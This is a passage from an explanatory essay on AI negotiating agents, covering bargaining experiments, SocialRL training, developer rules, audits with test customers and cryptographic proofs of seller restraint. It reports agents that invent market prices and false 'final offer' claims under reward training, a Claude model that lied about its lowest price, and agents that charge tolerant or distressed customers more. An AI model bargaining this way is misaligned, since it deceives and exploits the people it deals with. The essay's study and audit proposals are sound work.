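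| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 36.7% | 51.1% |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 40.2% | 52.2% |

The selfish agents usually outscored people but scored hardly better than the prosocial agents. Their selfishness mainly left people worse off and led to fewer deals. People won a reward for every game in which they outscored the agent, which may have made them more competitive than ordinary customers.

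In a 2023 experiment, Google DeepMind had 129 people play *Deal or No Deal* for money against five agents. The full set of items was worth 10 points to each player. When people played each other, they averaged 6.93 points. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* gives these averages for people and agents:

| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points |
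|---|---|---|
| Competitive, first version | 5.14 | 5.49 |
| Competitive, second version | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| Trained only by playing itself | 5.86 | 6.50 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 |
| Inequality-minimising | 7.39 | 5.98 |

People got more when bargaining with the inequality-minimising agent than with each other, and that agent still earned slightly more than either competitive agent. The agent trained only against itself earned half a point more than the inequality-minimising one, but the margins of error overlap.

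DeepMind trained more than 100 agents, had them play each other, and picked out the most competitive, most cooperative and fairest based on how they played, not what they were trained to do. The first competitive agent planned its moves using a measure that penalised inequality. The fairest used the product of the two sides' gains, which for the bicycle is 400 at $80 and 175 at $95. A company therefore can't assume that an agent with a fair-sounding goal will treat people fairly.

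The training partner also affects how an agent behaves. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained six agents for the same game and tested each in about 100 conversations with people. Three had a selfish reward, and three had the inequality penalty with a weight of 0.75. One selfish agent trained against a partner that imitated human conversations, most of which had ended in agreement. The partner accepted almost anything, so the agent never learned to compromise. In tests with people, 19.8% of its negotiations failed, and the people averaged 4.70 points.

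Another agent had the same selfish reward but was trained against a stubborn partner. Only 9.7% of its negotiations failed, and the people who bargained with it averaged 6.18 points, more than people got from any agent trained with the inequality penalty. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly. People were generally more satisfied with the agents trained to be fair, though they were almost as satisfied with this selfish agent.

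A company that trains its agent for profit should therefore at least have it practise with partners who refuse bad offers. This only partly protects customers, because an agent that can tell who will refuse still earns more by saving its better offers for those people.

### SocialRL and invented market prices

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe SocialRL, a more recent method from Microsoft. They argue that AI assistants' agreeable habits make them poor negotiators, and they trained a small language model to bargain harder. In price games, the model's reward was the share of the available price range it won for its side. A buyer's agent that got the bicycle for $70 would score (100 − 70) ÷ 40, or 0.75. This is the profit-alone reward, scaled from 0 to 1.

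In a game where the model bought goods from a seller, training raised its average score from 0.17 to 0.84. Before training, it revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and its opening offers averaged 96% of the most it could pay. After training, it almost never revealed its limit, and its opening offers averaged 36% of the most it could pay. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, still scored higher, at 0.99.

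The training also taught the model to make things up. In another game, based on Craigslist adverts, the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after the model learned to imitate example negotiations. The game contained no information about comparable prices, so the model invented some of what it told sellers. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation but don't report how many of the claims were false.

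Reinforcement learning didn't introduce the false claims, which were already common before it began. But it rewarded the model only for the final price, so it didn't discourage them. Phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" also became more common, and these are false too if the agent later makes a better offer.

One remedy is to add a list of real comparable prices to the game, check the agent's claims against it, and subtract a penalty for each false claim. The penalty has to outweigh what the agent can gain by lying. The bicycle seller's invented rival bid raised the most the buyer would pay by $8.75, so the penalty must be more than $8.75 if the checker catches every lie, and more than $17.50 if it catches half. The agent can still profit from lies that the checker never catches.

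Customers can learn little from an agent's pleasant tone about how it is treating them. In a game about sharing camping supplies, the proportion of a model's messages that were polite rose from 16% to 59% during training, while firm demands rose from 1% to 11%. Hua and colleagues tested the model only against other models, so nobody knows whether people would have believed its claims or liked its manner.

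### Whether instructions are enough

Most companies use a model that someone else has trained and give it written instructions on how to bargain. Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, suggests that such instructions may do little. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. When Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were also not significantly more likely to make a sale. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could easily be chance.

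This doesn't show that instructions never work, because the employees chose their own instructions and Claude bargained on both sides in a friendly market. In Herold and colleagues' experiments with people, the chatbot instructed to be competitive won better terms than the one instructed to be collaborative.

Those experiments also provide the closest evidence on whether a company could make its agent fair just by telling it to be. But a collaborative agent can be friendly to everyone and still give the least to people who don't argue. A better test would randomly assign customers to agents instructed to maximise profit, divide the gains evenly, or offer similar customers the same terms, and then compare prices as well as satisfaction.

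An agent told to "be fair" usually can't calculate an equal split because it doesn't know the other side's limit, and it may interpret "fair" in a way that suits its principal. A specific rule, such as giving everyone who haggles at least 10% off, avoids both problems.

Separate software can then enforce the rule. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) describes a purchasing system that checks every action its language model proposes before carrying it out. The system sets a maximum price based on its estimate of how likely sellers are to accept different prices. This resembles the first step of threshold pricing, but the maximum is the same for every seller the system contacts, including those who seem willing to accept less.

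### What developers ask of their models

Language model developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't invent a rival bid. The rule doesn't settle how much of the gains Claude may take for its own side, or whether consideration for the other party rules out threshold pricing.

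A shopper using a mattress shop's chat window has stronger protection than a car dealer emailed by a customer's agent. Under the constitution, the shopper counts as a user of Claude, even though Claude is bargaining for the shop. A business can limit what Claude does for users, but it may not have Claude manipulate them against their interests, for example with false urgency, or deceive them into thinking they are talking to a human. FishBargain's random warnings that an item may sell out would break that rule. The dealer is only the other party, so he is protected only by the shorter passage about honesty and consideration.

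OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, leave a similar gap. In the 2025 versions, the main rule on honesty is that the assistant should not, by default, mislead the user. This covers a shopper using the assistant, but a dealer negotiating with the shopper's agent isn't the user, so his protection depends more on general rules against following harmful or illegal instructions.

Written rules also don't guarantee good conduct, as Claude Opus 4.7 showed when it lied about its lowest price for a loaf of bread.

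Some tests of negotiating agents check only whether they are loyal. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent sells a used Honda Civic for someone who is asking $15,000 but would take $12,000. The buyer immediately asks for the lowest price, and the agent must not reveal it. That is a reasonable test, since most people accept keeping a price limit secret. But the seller also tells the agent not to mention that it is an AI. An agent can keep the limit secret and still disclose that it is an AI, so a test of acceptable bargaining should score secrecy about price and disclosure of being an AI separately.

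### An audit with test customers

Companies and regulators need to measure how an agent treats the people it bargains with. Four measures cover most of the practices that people have reason to object to. The last column applies them to the mattress sale, in which the shop would have accepted £800 and the tired shopper would have paid £940 and was charged £920.

| Measure | How to test it | The tired shopper |
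|---|---|---|
| Share of the gains | Use a test customer with a known limit | The shop takes (920 − 800) ÷ (940 − 800), or 86% |
| False statements | Compare claims about limits, rival buyers, stock and market prices with the shop's records | "We can't go below £920" is false |
| Spread of prices | Send pairs of customers who differ in one way | An alert shopper pays £870, so the spread is £50 |
| Response to distress | Add signs of tiredness or money trouble to the same conversation | The agent stops conceding sooner |

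Looking only at the share of the gains can mislead an auditor. Suppose the shop charges everyone £870. It takes 35% of the gains from a shopper who would have paid £1,000, but 88% from one who would have paid only £880. The second shopper gets a small share because she values the mattress less, not because the agent has taken advantage of her.

To look for threshold pricing, an auditor should hold the customer's maximum price constant and vary only her tolerance. Two test shoppers could each have a maximum of £940 for a mattress, with one accepting any price up to that amount and the other refusing anything above £870. Ordinary haggling would also get the stubborn shopper a better price, so the auditor should send both back to buy a second mattress. If the agent opens with a higher price for the shopper who gave in easily, it is using what it learned about her.

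A sensible minimum is that the agent never worsens its terms because a person shows signs of distress. A rule that always gave distressed people a discount would encourage others to fake distress. The auditor should also record whether the agent keeps pressing a distressed person or offers to hold the price until the next day.

Test customers have to behave consistently, which language models don't always do. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) handles this by having a simulator choose the test customer's price and decide whether to accept, while a language model only writes the message. An auditor could use the same design to keep the customer's decisions identical and vary a name, a dialect or a mention of debt. Ayres and Siegelman's testers did something similar in person by following one script at car dealerships.

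Software makes it easy to run enough conversations to detect price differences between groups. If prices for identical customers have a standard deviation of £30, about 140 conversations in each group would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of £10. Tests with simulated customers may still miss tactics that work only on people, so the auditor should also check records of real conversations. Those records rarely show the most a customer would have paid, but they show false claims and differences in price.

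Total gains are a poor substitute for these measures. Qian and colleagues found that groups with similar totals could bargain in very different ways. People made concessions out of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and agents that calculated the chance of acceptance bargained hard and often refused offers.

A company that claims its agent follows a policy also has to keep records that let an auditor check the claim. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an auditor needs the text and version of the policy in force and a record of what the agent did, and can't reach a verdict if a required part of the record is missing. For example, if a shop promises never to use estimates of customers' tolerance but doesn't record what information its agent used, nobody can confirm that it kept the promise.

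The company should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that an upgrade can alter how an agent bargains without any visible sign. A shop could pass an audit in March, switch to a newer model in April and start charging tolerant customers more without knowing it.

### Proof that an agent kept to its limits

An audit usually comes after customers have paid. In a theoretical paper from July 2026, Xie proposes a check before the buyer accepts a price. The seller would commit to a rule, such as leaving the buyer 30% of the item's estimated value. The seller's agent would use secure hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that the rule produced the price, and the buyer's agent would verify it.

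A complete proof has to show what the seller authorised, what kinds of data the agent used, and that the approved program calculated the price. Xie multiplies the coverage of these three parts, so if each covers 90% of what the buyer needs to know, together they cover only 73%. Other evidence links later feedback to the right transaction, so a seller can't disown its past transactions.

Xie argues that proof of a seller's restraint could let both sides bargain less aggressively. In one calculated example, a buyer who can't check the seller's conduct tells her agent to insist on at least 25% of the estimated value, but she lowers this to 5% once the seller can prove restraint. The seller's expected earnings rise by 29% before the cost of the proof. No one has tested this with real buyers, and a seller might value the proof mainly because it makes buyers less demanding.

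A simpler proof would show only that a price is within set limits. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes one that takes 80 milliseconds to produce on a high-end device and keeps the limits secret. It could confirm that an agent stayed within the range its principal had approved. But if the mattress shop approved any price from £800 to £940, the proof would be equally valid for £870 and £920.

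Xie's stronger proof can't establish what the item is worth to the buyer. Suppose the agent estimates that a mattress is worth £1,300 to a shopper and charges £910 to leave her 30% of that value. If it is worth only £940 to her, she keeps £30, or about 3%. The proof is still valid, because the agent applied the promised rule to its estimate. A proof also can't show that 30% was the right share to promise, and a proof about the price doesn't show whether the agent lied to her or wore her down in the chat.

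Proof can even hurt the buyer, who may accept a higher price if the seller proves that its agent honestly estimated a high value. Xie therefore expects companies to offer too little proof of restraint, because buyers get some of the benefit, and possibly too much of the proof that helps companies charge more.

The most relevant promise for threshold pricing is that the seller's agent won't use predictions of which customers will forgive a high price. Xie notes that a seller could use AI to make such predictions and then charge those customers more. A price cap wouldn't stop this below the cap, but a seller could prove that its agent didn't use the predictions as an input. When haggling, however, the agent has to read a shopper's replies and can learn from them how easily she gives in. The seller could largely prevent the agent from exploiting this by committing to the same schedule of concessions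 for everyone and proving that the agent followed it, though people who stopped haggling early would still pay more. A person bargaining alone can't check a cryptographic proof, so she would need her own agent or an independent body to check it.
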